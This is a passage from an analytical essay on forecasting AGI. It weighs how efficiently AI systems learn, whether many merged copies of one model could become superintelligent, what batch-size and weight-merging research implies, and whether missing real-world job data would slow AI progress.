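Whether efficient learning is necessary depends on which learning the criterion covers. Some researchers think even training must be efficient. Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, who thinks a truly intelligent system would have "read far less than us". In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that a system's generality is independent of its intelligence. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general although they could barely express themselves. On that view, a model can be general however much text it took to train.

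Patel accepts that wasteful training can still pay, since a company can spread its cost over billions of sessions. Such training can produce striking results. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

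A mathematician who takes in 2,000 words every waking hour until the age of 60 will have taken in about 700 million words. If Claude's training data is similar in size to what Patel estimates for leading models, at least 10 trillion tokens, Claude needed more than 14,000 times as much text. A system can therefore help solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics despite learning very inefficiently during training. Forecasters who treated that inefficiency as a barrier would have been badly wrong. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

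The proof is weaker evidence about how efficiently Claude learns on the job. Work on an open problem involves finding out which ideas fail, so Claude may have learned a lot along the way. Slow learners can also succeed more easily in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can easily check any number of attempts. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", but a lot of work can't be tested that way.

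Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives several examples of skills that are hard to test in this way, such as winning a court case or an election. A result may take months, and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times to see which decision mattered. Patel argues that a system has to learn such skills from little experience because little is available. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue more broadly that a system must keep updating what it knows because the world is so much more complex than any AI or simulator. Neither argument includes a required learning speed, so both support the need for some learning on the job more strongly than the need for human-level efficiency.

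#### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the focus on human-like learning is a mistake. He compares it to trying to build a bird when the industry is already turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. In his view, AGI does not require an AI that can simply replace a human employee. In a comment on Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compares work on sample efficiency to a career spent correcting weaknesses instead of using strengths. He says matching the brain might require $100 trillion of research.

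Patel replied that comparing AI with people helps identify what researchers must solve before AGI. He added that if models are already this useful without efficient learning, models that combined efficient learning with the speed and coordination of computers would be far more powerful.

Lambert's argument in Interconnects is narrower than his comment suggests, because he accepts that AI systems need to learn on the job and objects only to one method. He expects them to learn continually through larger inputs and better memory software rather than changes to their weights. He agrees that language models are "hopeless" at continual learning without such additions. Astra's results support him on the method, since memory features greatly improved its play without updating its weights. The milestone allows either method, because it only concerns how much experience a system needs. Lambert also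 says that this sort of learning may not lead to what AI leaders call superintelligence.

Efficient training is therefore not necessary for AGI in the ordinary sense. Learning on the job probably is, because much of what an employee needs to know is private or changes over time. However, AI could transform the economy or AI research before it reached either standard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that "recursive AI", which could do all AI research and development without people, might arrive before or after AGI.

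### Four imagined systems

Applying the definitions to simplified systems shows where they disagree. This comparison uses ARC Prize's fuller learning definition and OpenAI's economic definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

| Imagined system | Learning definition | Ten-ability definition | Economic definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient but ignorant | Passes, if its education counts as learning | Fails, with at most 70 points | Fails until someone educates it |
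| Competent but frozen | Fails | Fails, with at most 89 points | Could pass while work stays the same |
| Efficient only in digital tasks | Fails, because people also learn physical skills | Could pass | Depends on how much valuable work is digital |
| Efficient but forgetful | Passes unless skills have to last | Fails, with at most 90 points | Fails at jobs that take long to learn |

The ignorant system has excellent training efficiency but would do badly at work. On-the-job learning depends heavily on earlier knowledge, as players of the disguised platform game found when they could no longer recognise a ladder. A system that had never heard of money would take far longer than 40 hours to learn bookkeeping, so it would fail the draft milestone at first, even if it later became a bookkeeper with no more total experience than a person. A forecast of when this system will reach the milestone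 should include the time needed to educate it.

The frozen system fares worst under the learning definition. If it could do every desk job that existed on the day of its release, it would be enormously valuable, and if it could also do AI research, it might help build its successor. Yet it would repeat the same mistake for the same client until its developer released an update, and a new tax law would make it a worse accountant. Real systems are less rigid, since they can at least read the new law. It would be a mistake for a forecast of economic or scientific change to ignore such a system just because it isn't an AGI.

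A system that learns efficiently only in digital tasks would pass the draft milestone, which covers desk jobs. Whether to call it an AGI is largely a matter of wording, provided the forecaster specifies which jobs the forecast includes. But the restriction to digital tasks matters if a forecaster uses the system's success at programming to predict progress in construction or laboratory biology.

The forgetful system could get full marks in ARC Prize's games, which people usually finish or abandon within minutes. But its value at work depends on how long its memory lasts. If a job takes four weeks to learn and the system forgets everything after five weeks, it does one useful week of work in every five. Patel says that even an AI that became an Einstein during a session would be wasted if the learning never reached its weights.

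A longer input would delay the forgetting but require more storage. Llama 3 70B, an older model that Patel uses as an example, stores about 320 kilobytes of temporary data for every token in its input. Six months of full-time work at 2,000 words an hour comes to roughly 2 million tokens, which would need about 670 gigabytes, nearly five times the size of the model's weights. That covers only language, and an employee also looks at screens. Newer designs need less storage, and Lambert cites an estimate from the AI model GPT-5 Pro that all the writing on Interconnects would come to only 500,000 tokens, so longer inputs may be enough for some jobs.

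For longer ones, Patel suggests on-policy self-distillation. At the end of a session, developers would train the original model to make the same predictions as the version with the whole session in its input. If that worked without damaging older skills, the system would keep the lessons in its weights after the session ended.

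## How to estimate what many copies of one learner gain by sharing experience

A method that kept one session's lessons in the weights might also work on the sessions of many copies at once. Patel thinks this would be enough to produce superintelligence. He made the argument in his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast and put it to Sutskever later that year:

1. A company builds one system that learns jobs about as well as a person does.
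2. It runs many copies of the system, which take different jobs.
3. It combines what the copies learn, so that every copy has all of it. This is pooled learning.
4. The company then has one system that can do every job in the economy, which no person can.

None of these steps requires improving the system's original learning algorithm. In the interview, Patel said such a model "functionally becomes superintelligent even without any sort of recursive self-improvement".

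When Patel asked whether he expected an intelligence explosion from this, Sutskever predicted rapid economic growth but said its speed was hard to know, because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. He didn't say whether merging would work. A forecaster can therefore cite Sutskever for the claims about the learner and its deployment, but only Patel for the claim that merging makes it superintelligent.

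In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company staffed entirely by AIs that copy and merge themselves. He opens the essay by saying he is 25% sure it is roughly right.

### Copying, speed and merging

The argument combines the advantages of copying, speed and merging, which a forecaster should estimate separately. Copying lets a company train one excellent AI accountant and then run a million copies of it. This doesn't require merging, because each new copy starts with "all the knowledge accumulated by its predecessors", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). Speed lets each copy do the same thinking in less time. Merging combines the experience of copies that have done different things.

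Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which only partly match these advantages. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*).

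Adding copies moves a system towards collective superintelligence, but it is a poor substitute for making one copy faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one.

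A system whose copies all share the same knowledge would be closer to what Bostrom calls a "unified super-intellect" than to a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence". A chemist and a patent lawyer have to explain things to each other, whereas a merged copy would know both subjects. Merging alone wouldn't make the system a quality superintelligence, because it might know each subject only as well as an ordinary chemist or patent lawyer does.

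### What a million copies would learn in a year

A million copies running all year would work 8.76 billion hours (1,000,000 × 8,760). A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this is about 4.4 million work-years, or 110,000 careers of 40 years each. This assumes the copies work at human pace. Copies that thought ten times faster would gain ten times the experience only in work that never has to wait for a customer, a delivery or a court.

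Running many copies might take a great deal of computing. In a comment on the essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt estimates that a brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and says that single training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. If his figure covers about 30 years, a million copies that needed no more computing than brains would use 10²⁸ operations a year, as many as ten such training runs. Greenblatt thinks a system that matched the best human learners in both efficiency and computing use would become vastly superhuman almost at once. He therefore suspects that real systems will learn less efficiently or need more computing for each lesson. If they needed 100 times more computing, the same 10²⁸ operations a year would run 10,000 copies instead of a million.

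#### Repeated lessons

Copies in similar jobs will learn many of the same things. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to each learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

The gain depends on how rare the useful lessons are. A thousand copies accumulate about 4,400 work-years in a year. If a lesson comes up once in 1,000 work-years, they have a 99% chance of encountering it that year, so increasing the number of copies to a million would add almost nothing. If it comes up once in a million work-years, a thousand copies have a 0.4% chance of encountering it and a million have a 99% chance. The additional copies are useful mainly for learning from rare events. Such events may matter a lot in medicine, where a dangerous drug interaction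 might affect one patient in a million, and much less in writing slide presentations.

Patel suggests that the benefit may follow a power law in the number of copies. In a simple version, the number of different lessons grows as experience raised to some power a. If a is 1, no lesson repeats, but if a is 0.5, ten times the experience brings only about three times as many lessons.

#### Lessons that are useless elsewhere

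A lot of what people learn at work is useful only to their employer. Patel describes a biologist whose job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a company could easily train a model to do this. Patel answers that each lab prepares its slides differently, so the training would have to be repeated for each new lab and each small task. A copy working in one lab could pass on general knowledge about macrophages, but a copy in another lab would have little use for the details of the first lab's stain. Firms may also refuse to share their records, even when the lessons in them would be useful elsewhere.

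For a rough estimate, suppose half of what anyone learns in a job is local in this sense. The table compares a merged system arriving at a new employer with a person who has worked there for 40 years. It gives the number of lessons the system knows for each lesson the person knows, after removing the local half:

| Effect of ten times the experience | All million copies in one occupation | 1,000 copies in each of 1,000 occupations |
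|---|---|---|
| Ten times the lessons (a = 1) | 55,000 | 55 |
| Six times (a = 0.8) | 5,400 | 21 |
| Three times (a = 0.5) | 165 | 5 |
| Twice (a = 0.3) | 16 | 2 |

For example, 1,000 copies in one occupation gain about 110 times the experience of a 40-year career. The square root of 110 is about 10.5, and half of that is about 5.

Nobody has measured a for work experience, so the table mainly shows how much the gain depends on it. The 110,000 careers of experience could amount to only twice one veteran's knowledge in each occupation. That would still be remarkable, because the system would have that knowledge in 1,000 occupations at once. The table also counts all lessons equally. The most common lessons are probably also the most useful, and the veteran already knows those, so knowing five times as many lessons would not make the system five times as good at the job.

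### How copies could combine what they learn

The calculation assumes that merging loses nothing. No existing method achieves that, and the main candidates fail in different ways.

#### Shared notes

Copies can already write down what they learn for others to read. Notes are easy to inspect and correct, and one useful note can help every copy immediately. But if a million copies each wrote 500 words a day, they would add half a billion words, far too much for a model to read before each task, so the system would have to find the few notes relevant to that task. In Asawa and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 gained much more from software that retrieved relevant memories than from a notepad it edited itself.

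Notes also leave things out. Patel says the coding agent Claude Code often undoes its own earlier improvements because the summary of its previous work leaves out the reasons for them. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests putting the reasons in code comments, where the agent will see them before making a change.

Mowshowitz also thinks Patel underestimates written instruction in his saxophone example. An AI pupil could read millions of words, build its own tools, and return to exactly the same state for each new attempt. Mowshowitz says that with enough work he could write a program to make a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. His argument is convincing for skills that someone can turn into software, because a program is a kind of note that any copy can run without having to interpret it. It is less convincing for skills that nobody knows how to program,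 such as judging whether a nervous client is about to leave.

#### Training on pooled records

A company could instead train one model on records of all the copies' work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a version suggested by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. Commenting on Patel's earlier essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a cruder beginning, in which developers retrain a model on recent work experience every week and later every day.

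Training can capture habits that are hard to put into words. It can also combine lessons that seem to conflict, provided the records include enough context. One client may record a sale when the invoice goes out and another when the money arrives. A model can learn both methods if the records name the client, but if privacy rules require the company to remove the names, the model learns only that bookkeepers do it both ways.

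Each round of training can also overwrite earlier skills, so the company would have to mix in old material or otherwise protect them.

#### Averaging the weights

If each copy has updated its own weights, the cheapest way to merge them is to average the changes. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested this with 10,866 merged models. Starting from one base model of each size, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they trained separate experts in nine fields, including algebra, physics and programming. They then merged different combinations and measured how well the results predicted text from those fields. For a base model of a given size, the average loss closely followed

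$$L = L_{\infty} + \frac{A}{k+b}$$

where k is the number of merged experts, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited experts, and A and b are constants. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six experts. In the simplest case, where b is zero, five experts give 80% of all the improvement over a single expert that averaging can ever give, and a million more could add only the other 20%.

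This limit comes from averaging. Each expert's change to the weights has a part that all the experts share and a part that differs between them. Averaging more experts cancels more of the differences, which lowers the loss, but it also shrinks each expert's own contribution to 1/k of its original size, where k is the number of experts. With a million copies, an insight that only one of them had would almost vanish. This is nearly the opposite of Patel's merging, in which every copy gets everything that any copy learned.

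Averaging still works well for a few experts. Wang and colleagues found that it came close to training one model on all the fields together, with negligible computing. Larger models also merged better. Two of the methods they tested trim or mask some of the changes to reduce conflicts between experts, but the methods differed little in larger models with more experts. The experiment covered only text prediction in nine well-defined subjects, so it provides little evidence about merging a year of experience from thousands of jobs. The theory also assumes equal weights, and a method that learned how much weight to give each expert on each question might avoid the dilution.

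*What fully automated firms will look like* proposes more direct methods, such as letting models exchange their internal representations or editing particular weights to insert an insight. These would come closest to the merging that Patel's argument depends on, but he does not explain how to find the right weights.

### Why extra copies eventually stop speeding up learning

Reinforcement learning already pools learning on a small scale, because a single update to the weights combines lessons from many copies' attempts. Researchers call this group of attempts, or of examples in other kinds of training, a batch. Experiments with batch size therefore give some of the best evidence on how many copies can usefully learn together.

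Each update moves the weights in a direction estimated from a batch of examples. A small batch gives a noisy estimate because it reflects the peculiarities of a few examples. A larger batch averages out the noise and allows a bigger step. Once the direction is clear, more examples hardly improve it, and the weights have to move before the next direction can be estimated.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed this trade-off in a formula:

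$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

S is the number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples. S_min is the number of updates needed with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. The total number of examples is the batch size times the number of updates, so if x is the batch size divided by its critical value, the formula becomes

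$$\frac{S}{S_{\min}}=1+\frac{1}{x}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{E}{E_{\min}}=1+x$$

Suppose the critical batch size for some skill is 10,000 attempts, and each copy contributes one attempt to every update:

| Copies | x | Updates, compared with the minimum | Attempts, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1.1 times | 11 times |
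| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.01 times | 101 times |

Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 10,000 makes learning more than five times faster, but increasing it from 100,000 to a million saves only 8% of the time and uses nine times as many attempts.

#### How large the critical value is

The 10,000 in this example is close to the limit that researchers at Tencent found for mathematics problems. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model answered each problem eight times, and the researchers varied the number of problems per update from 64 to 4,096. The model learned about the same amount from each answer up to 1,024 problems, or 8,192 answers, but less at 2,048 problems and above. The researchers adjusted only the step size for each batch size, so better tuning might raise the limit. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning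 for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), performance levelled off at a batch size of about 2,048.

Other tasks have very different limits. McCandlish and colleagues reported critical values from 20, for a small program that compresses pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million, for the team video game Dota 2. They expected harder and more varied tasks to have higher values, because each example has less in common with the others. This favours pooled learning, since a mixture of a thousand occupations is far more varied than a set of mathematics problems. The Dota figure counts moments of play, though, and one copy produces many of them in each game, so reaching it takes fewer than 10 million copies.

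The limit also depends on the training method. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) examines training with a critic, a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going. A critic can reduce the noise, which makes small batches more useful and reduces the benefit of many copies. A bad critic points the updates in the wrong direction, and larger batches can't correct that. *Two Clocks* (2026), which applies the same 1 + x formula to language models, adds that the critical value falls when developers use larger steps.

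For ordinary training on text, Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the limit directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) by restarting training with different batch sizes. The limit rose quickly from nearly zero during training, then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for models with both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also found that McCandlish and colleagues' shortcut, which predicts the limit from the noise in the updates, gave values several orders of magnitude too low. Forecasters should therefore be wary of limits that nobody has measured directly.

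#### A year of records and a monthly task

At 2,000 words an hour, the rate used earlier for people, a million copies would take in 17.5 trillion words a year, which is within the range of Patel's estimates for the training data of a leading model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a rule that helps estimate how long a company would need to train on all of it. In this rule, the critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. For 17.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives a batch of about 38 million tokens and about 460,000 updates. At ten seconds per update, training would take 53 days. This is a long extrapolation, because the paper applied the rule to at most 152 billion tokens, but the result agrees with the weeks or months that companies already spend on pre-training.

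The volume of pooled records alone would therefore not overwhelm present methods. The delay is more serious when the copies have to learn a skill by trial and error and each trial is slow. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* trained a model for 200 updates on its command-line tasks. If learning to close a firm's monthly books took 200 updates, and each had to wait for the next month-end, training would take almost 17 years, whether there were ten thousand copies or a million. A person might learn the same task in three or four months. A system trained this way would not have reached the learning-efficiency milestone for that job, however many copies it had.

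The methods that learn the most from scarce data may also benefit least from extra copies. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studied models that read the same limited text many times. The best results came from batches of about 64 sequences, probably because the noise in small batches discourages memorising. Developers of similar models have used batches of 512 to 2,048. Smaller batches require more updates, made one after another. Min extrapolates that getting nearly everything out of 10 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model could take over 20 years. Faster updates or accepting a slightly worse model would shorten this.

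All of these limits apply to training that repeatedly adjusts weights according to an average. They don't apply to a shared database, where one copy's note about a new tax form is available to every other copy as soon as it is saved. They may not apply to a system that reaches the milestone either, because it might learn as a person can, from a single mistake without averaging it with thousands of others. Such a system might gain much more from its millionth copy than the formula would give, provided that copy had met something new.

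### Whether knowing every job is superintelligence

If merging works and one system can do every job as well as an experienced employee, it would have a breadth that no person has ever had. But Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote, requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A system that was merely competent at surgery, tax law and physics would not meet that standard in any of the three.

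The collective definition is easier to meet, but a million competent copies might not meet it either. They would do the work of about 4.4 million people, roughly the workforce of a small country. To qualify, they would have to outperform existing companies, governments and academic fields by a wide margin, since these are already collective intelligences in the loose sense that *Superintelligence 5* uses.

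One good reason to think that merging could produce deeper skill as well as breadth is that experience can take a learner past the human range. AlphaZero became better at chess and Go than any person by playing far more games than anyone could in a lifetime. If skill at ordinary jobs also keeps improving with experience, a system with a hundred careers' worth in each occupation might surpass the best specialists. But AlphaZero learned from games with clear results. An AI consultant may never find out whether its advice was better than the alternative, and a million consultants who misread the same kind of evidence would share the same mistake.

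The other reason is that some problems need several kinds of expertise at once. A merged system designing a drug would know the chemistry, the regulator's likely objections and the problems of manufacturing it, so it could reject in seconds a bad idea that a human team would spend months on. This seems plausible, but it is a reason to expect better solutions only to problems that span several fields. It doesn't imply that the system would be better at chemistry itself.

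More copies might also make more discoveries. *What fully automated firms will look like* cites historical evidence that larger populations come up with more ideas, and predicts that firms with millions of AIs will benefit in the same way. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* disagrees, using four lists of important advances. Between 1800 and 2000, advances per scientist on those lists fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so the total stayed about the same. The commenter's explanation is that the scientific community can't read most of what it produces. If so, merged copies might do much better, because they could share findings without reading each other's papers.

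Another commenter, who worked on the material graphene, thinks the easy discoveries ran out. Many laboratories could repeat the first experiment, which was simple, but later ones required several flawless layers and precisely placed wires. If so, pooled knowledge would help researchers design the next experiment but would not make it easy. The commenter also doubts that science would advance as fast today with as few scientists as it had in the 1700s, which is a strong objection to the claim that the number of scientists makes no difference. Neither comment includes supporting data, so both are better treated as hypotheses than as evidence.

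The quality of the learner that a company copies may matter more than any of this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in office work, while copies of one AI model are all about equally capable, so either all of them match the best employees or none do. Since the draft milestone requires only median ability, a forecaster could require separate evidence for the step from median to best. For example, judges could compare the merged system's work with that of the leading specialists in each of 20 fields, without knowing which is which. If the system usually won, the pooled experience would have given it expertise within individual fields as well as breadth.

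## How to check whether missing real-world data limits the learner

Pooled learning only works if the copies have jobs to learn from. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that getting AI into those jobs is the slow part. Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, is answering people who expect AI to become superintelligent at everything inside a data centre soon after it takes over AI research. His argument has five steps:

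1. Most skills take practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies don't have data that would let a model practise.
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because for most tasks the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fix it either.
5. The data will therefore appear only as AI goes to work throughout the economy.

Reed cites the unevenness of AI's abilities as evidence that it needs to practise. Models that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam could still lose at noughts and crosses, which would be odd if all their skills rose together with some general intelligence. He adds that at Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI, an engineer may spend a week correcting a single observed failure. This is good evidence about how present models learn. A system that had reached the learning-efficiency milestone would need less practice, but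 still some.

To judge how much data is missing, Reed suggests imagining how well AI would program if the internet had never existed. He guesses that making up the loss would take tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most tasks are in that position now. GitHub holds actual programs, but for most other work the internet holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. One of his examples, from May, was that models could give fluent advice about board games they played badly. That example is weaker now, because by the autumn leading models were scoring about as well as people on Epoch AI's obscure board game. However, they had ten playthroughs to practise on, so the result fits his first step well.

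His third step is true of a system confined to a data centre, since even a perfect learner can't learn without data. Missing data is much less of an obstacle for a system that can start work. The newly hired accountant also starts with no record of which clients send their receipts late, and she gets that data by doing the job.

### Why simulated practice might not help

A company could try to avoid the wait by having AI practise on simulated jobs. Reed's main objection is that automated researchers couldn't tell whether the AI had done the simulated job well. He cites a finding about SWE-bench, a programming test, that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Since graders can be that wrong about code, he doubts that a score on a simulated restaurant would be much evidence of how well an AI could run a real one. The essay's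 title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on its own tests without getting much better at the work.

A newer robotics study, *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models could judge recordings of robots handling objects. When people supplied a detailed scoring guide, GPT-6 Astra graded whole recordings more accurately than the researchers' own model did. But when the models had only the robot's instructions and had to find the half-second steps at which it failed, Astra found none of them, and no other general model found more than 11.7%. The researchers' model, trained on people's judgements of such actions, found 53.3%, although it also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures.

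The test used only 40 recordings, but it supports Reed's claim that a very capable model can be a poor judge of unfamiliar work. The better judge was a much smaller model with some human labels, so a company may need people to assess only a sample of the work.

Reed also raises a more speculative objection, borrowed from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes known only when they choose between real products, so no simulator could contain it beforehand, however intelligent its designer. This is convincing for a new product but has little bearing on bookkeeping, where the correct entry doesn't depend on anyone's undiscovered tastes.

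### Whether a learning method works outside the data centre

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, responds to this kind of argument. It considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software advances accelerate AI progress while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Forethought expects this to produce a learning algorithm at least as efficient as a person's. Such a learner would need no more experience of each job than a person does, and it could learn from data as messy as the data people learn from. Missing data could also slow the AI research itself, but that is a separate problem.

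Forethought argues that people who expect a method developed on digital tasks to fail in an office or a hospital are confusing trained networks with the algorithms that train them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, began as a way to process text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people can learn string theory with brains that evolved for hunting on the savanna.

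The distinction is correct, but the three examples support different conclusions. Chess and Go both have fixed rules and a definite winner, so AlphaZero's success at both is weak evidence about work that lacks them. The transformer has worked on very different kinds of data, but it often needed enormous amounts of data in the new field, and still does in robot control. Its history therefore shows that a design can work in many fields without being efficient in all of them. The brain is the best example because it learns efficiently almost everywhere. However, evolution tested brains on real problems, which Reed says a data centre lacks. He asks how automated researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a realistic set of problems to try them on.

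Forethought proposes developing the method on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government computer systems. The company would add a few real jobs and keep revising until the method worked on all of them. This would probably catch a method that worked only on puzzles, but it might miss one that depended on quick, clear feedback, because the easiest digital tasks to use are those a computer can score immediately. At least some of the real jobs should therefore be ones where results come late or are open to dispute.

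### A thousand people for four months

To estimate how long data collection would take, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months. It says this would give AI 300 years' worth of experience. The total is 4,000 months, or about 333 years, so the 300-year figure is slightly conservative. That is about eight 40-year careers per job.

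The plan also looks affordable. At 2,000 working hours a year, each person would record about 667 hours. Covering the 894 occupations in the US government's database would take 894,000 people, roughly half a percent of American workers, and produce about 600 million hours of recordings. Paying each person an extra $10 an hour would cost about $6 billion. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data. Processing the recordings would cost less. Leng and colleagues estimate that their system labels an hour of video for 72 cents, or about $430 million for all the recordings, though they designed it for video of people and robots handling objects, not office screens.

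But 333 years of experience collected this way covers only four months of calendar time. It includes thousands of month-end closes, but no year-long project from start to finish and no consequences that took more than four months to appear. The learner also can't tell from a recording what would have happened if a salesperson had waited a day to send an email, so it would still need some supervised attempts of its own, as a human trainee does.

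Reed also thinks practical problems could add several years. He told Transformer that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, the first round of data probably wouldn't work, and researchers would need time to learn how to use it. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training tasks for AI developers, says that experts are scarce and that anyone who goes too fast will "just produce slop". His warning applies to today's methods, which need carefully prepared tasks. A more efficient learner could use rougher material, so the delay depends partly on whether AI has reached human-level learning efficiency.

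Some jobs are done by fewer than 1,000 people. If only one person knows how a factory schedules its oldest machine, four months of recording gives only four months of experience. Forethought accepts that AI would then have to shadow that person, like an apprentice. A human successor would have to do the same, so this wouldn't make the AI learn more slowly than a person, but the AI would lose the advantage of learning from many people at once.

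### Whether anyone will hand the data over

All this assumes that people cooperate. Forethought's biggest doubt is whether firms will, because a firm's knowledge of its own work may be its main advantage over its competitors. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Forethought thinks a high enough price would persuade reluctant firms to sell their data, since the data would be worth more to an AI company than to the firm. But it also describes how such a sale could fail. Suppose three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9, an average of $3 each. If only two sold, the industry would earn $5, but the third company would take $4 of that because only it would have something scarce. The two sellers would share $1, less than the $2 they earned before. If all three sold, at least one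 would get $3 or less and could earn $4 by holding out. So the sale could collapse even though everyone could gain from it.

The example works only if nobody can replace the missing data. Replacing it is easier for an efficient learner, which needs little data. Reed notes that an AI company could build its own factories and pay the workers to wear cameras, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. Forethought prefers an exclusive deal, in which the AI learns from one firm's data and works only for that firm. This would probably persuade more firms to share their data, but it gives up much of the pooled learning that Patel's argument for superintelligence depends on. A forecaster who relies on exclusive deals therefore can't also assume that every copy learns what every other copy knows.

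Employees may resist too. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log its staff's keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI. More than 1,500 people signed a petition, and Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or apply for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). In late June Meta paused the programme because it had left sensitive data exposed, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). By September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the programme had been suspended after protests and an internal leak. Meta is one of the richest AI developers and was recording its own offices, so other employers may find it at least as hard to record their staff. But people who volunteer for good pay may object much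 less than people whose employer simply announces the recording.

The law could add further delay. In October the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about how Scale AI monitors the freelancers who help train AI systems. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and regulators had found no wrongdoing when Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) appeared. Forethought doubts that the law will be a major barrier outside heavily regulated industries, since firms already store sensitive data with cloud providers and could train a model without the data leaving their own computers.

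Overall, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, because firms that held out would lose to firms that didn't. This argument is plausible for industries with many similar firms, but harder to apply to hospitals, courts and monopolies, which can refuse for years without going out of business.

Automation is less even in the mathematical model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), where data comes from doing the work and helps AI with similar tasks. It can spread very quickly through a group of related industries while barely touching the rest. With a fixed stock of capital, automation always slows eventually, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. In the simplest such case, if that share halved between years five and ten, the next halving would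 take ten years and the one after that twenty. AI could do the remaining tasks, but people keep them because they do them more cheaply. However, the model holds the return on data fixed, and an efficient learner would raise it. The model also produces explosive growth once capital can accumulate, so it isn't a general argument that AI's effects will be slow.

### Sorting occupations by three questions

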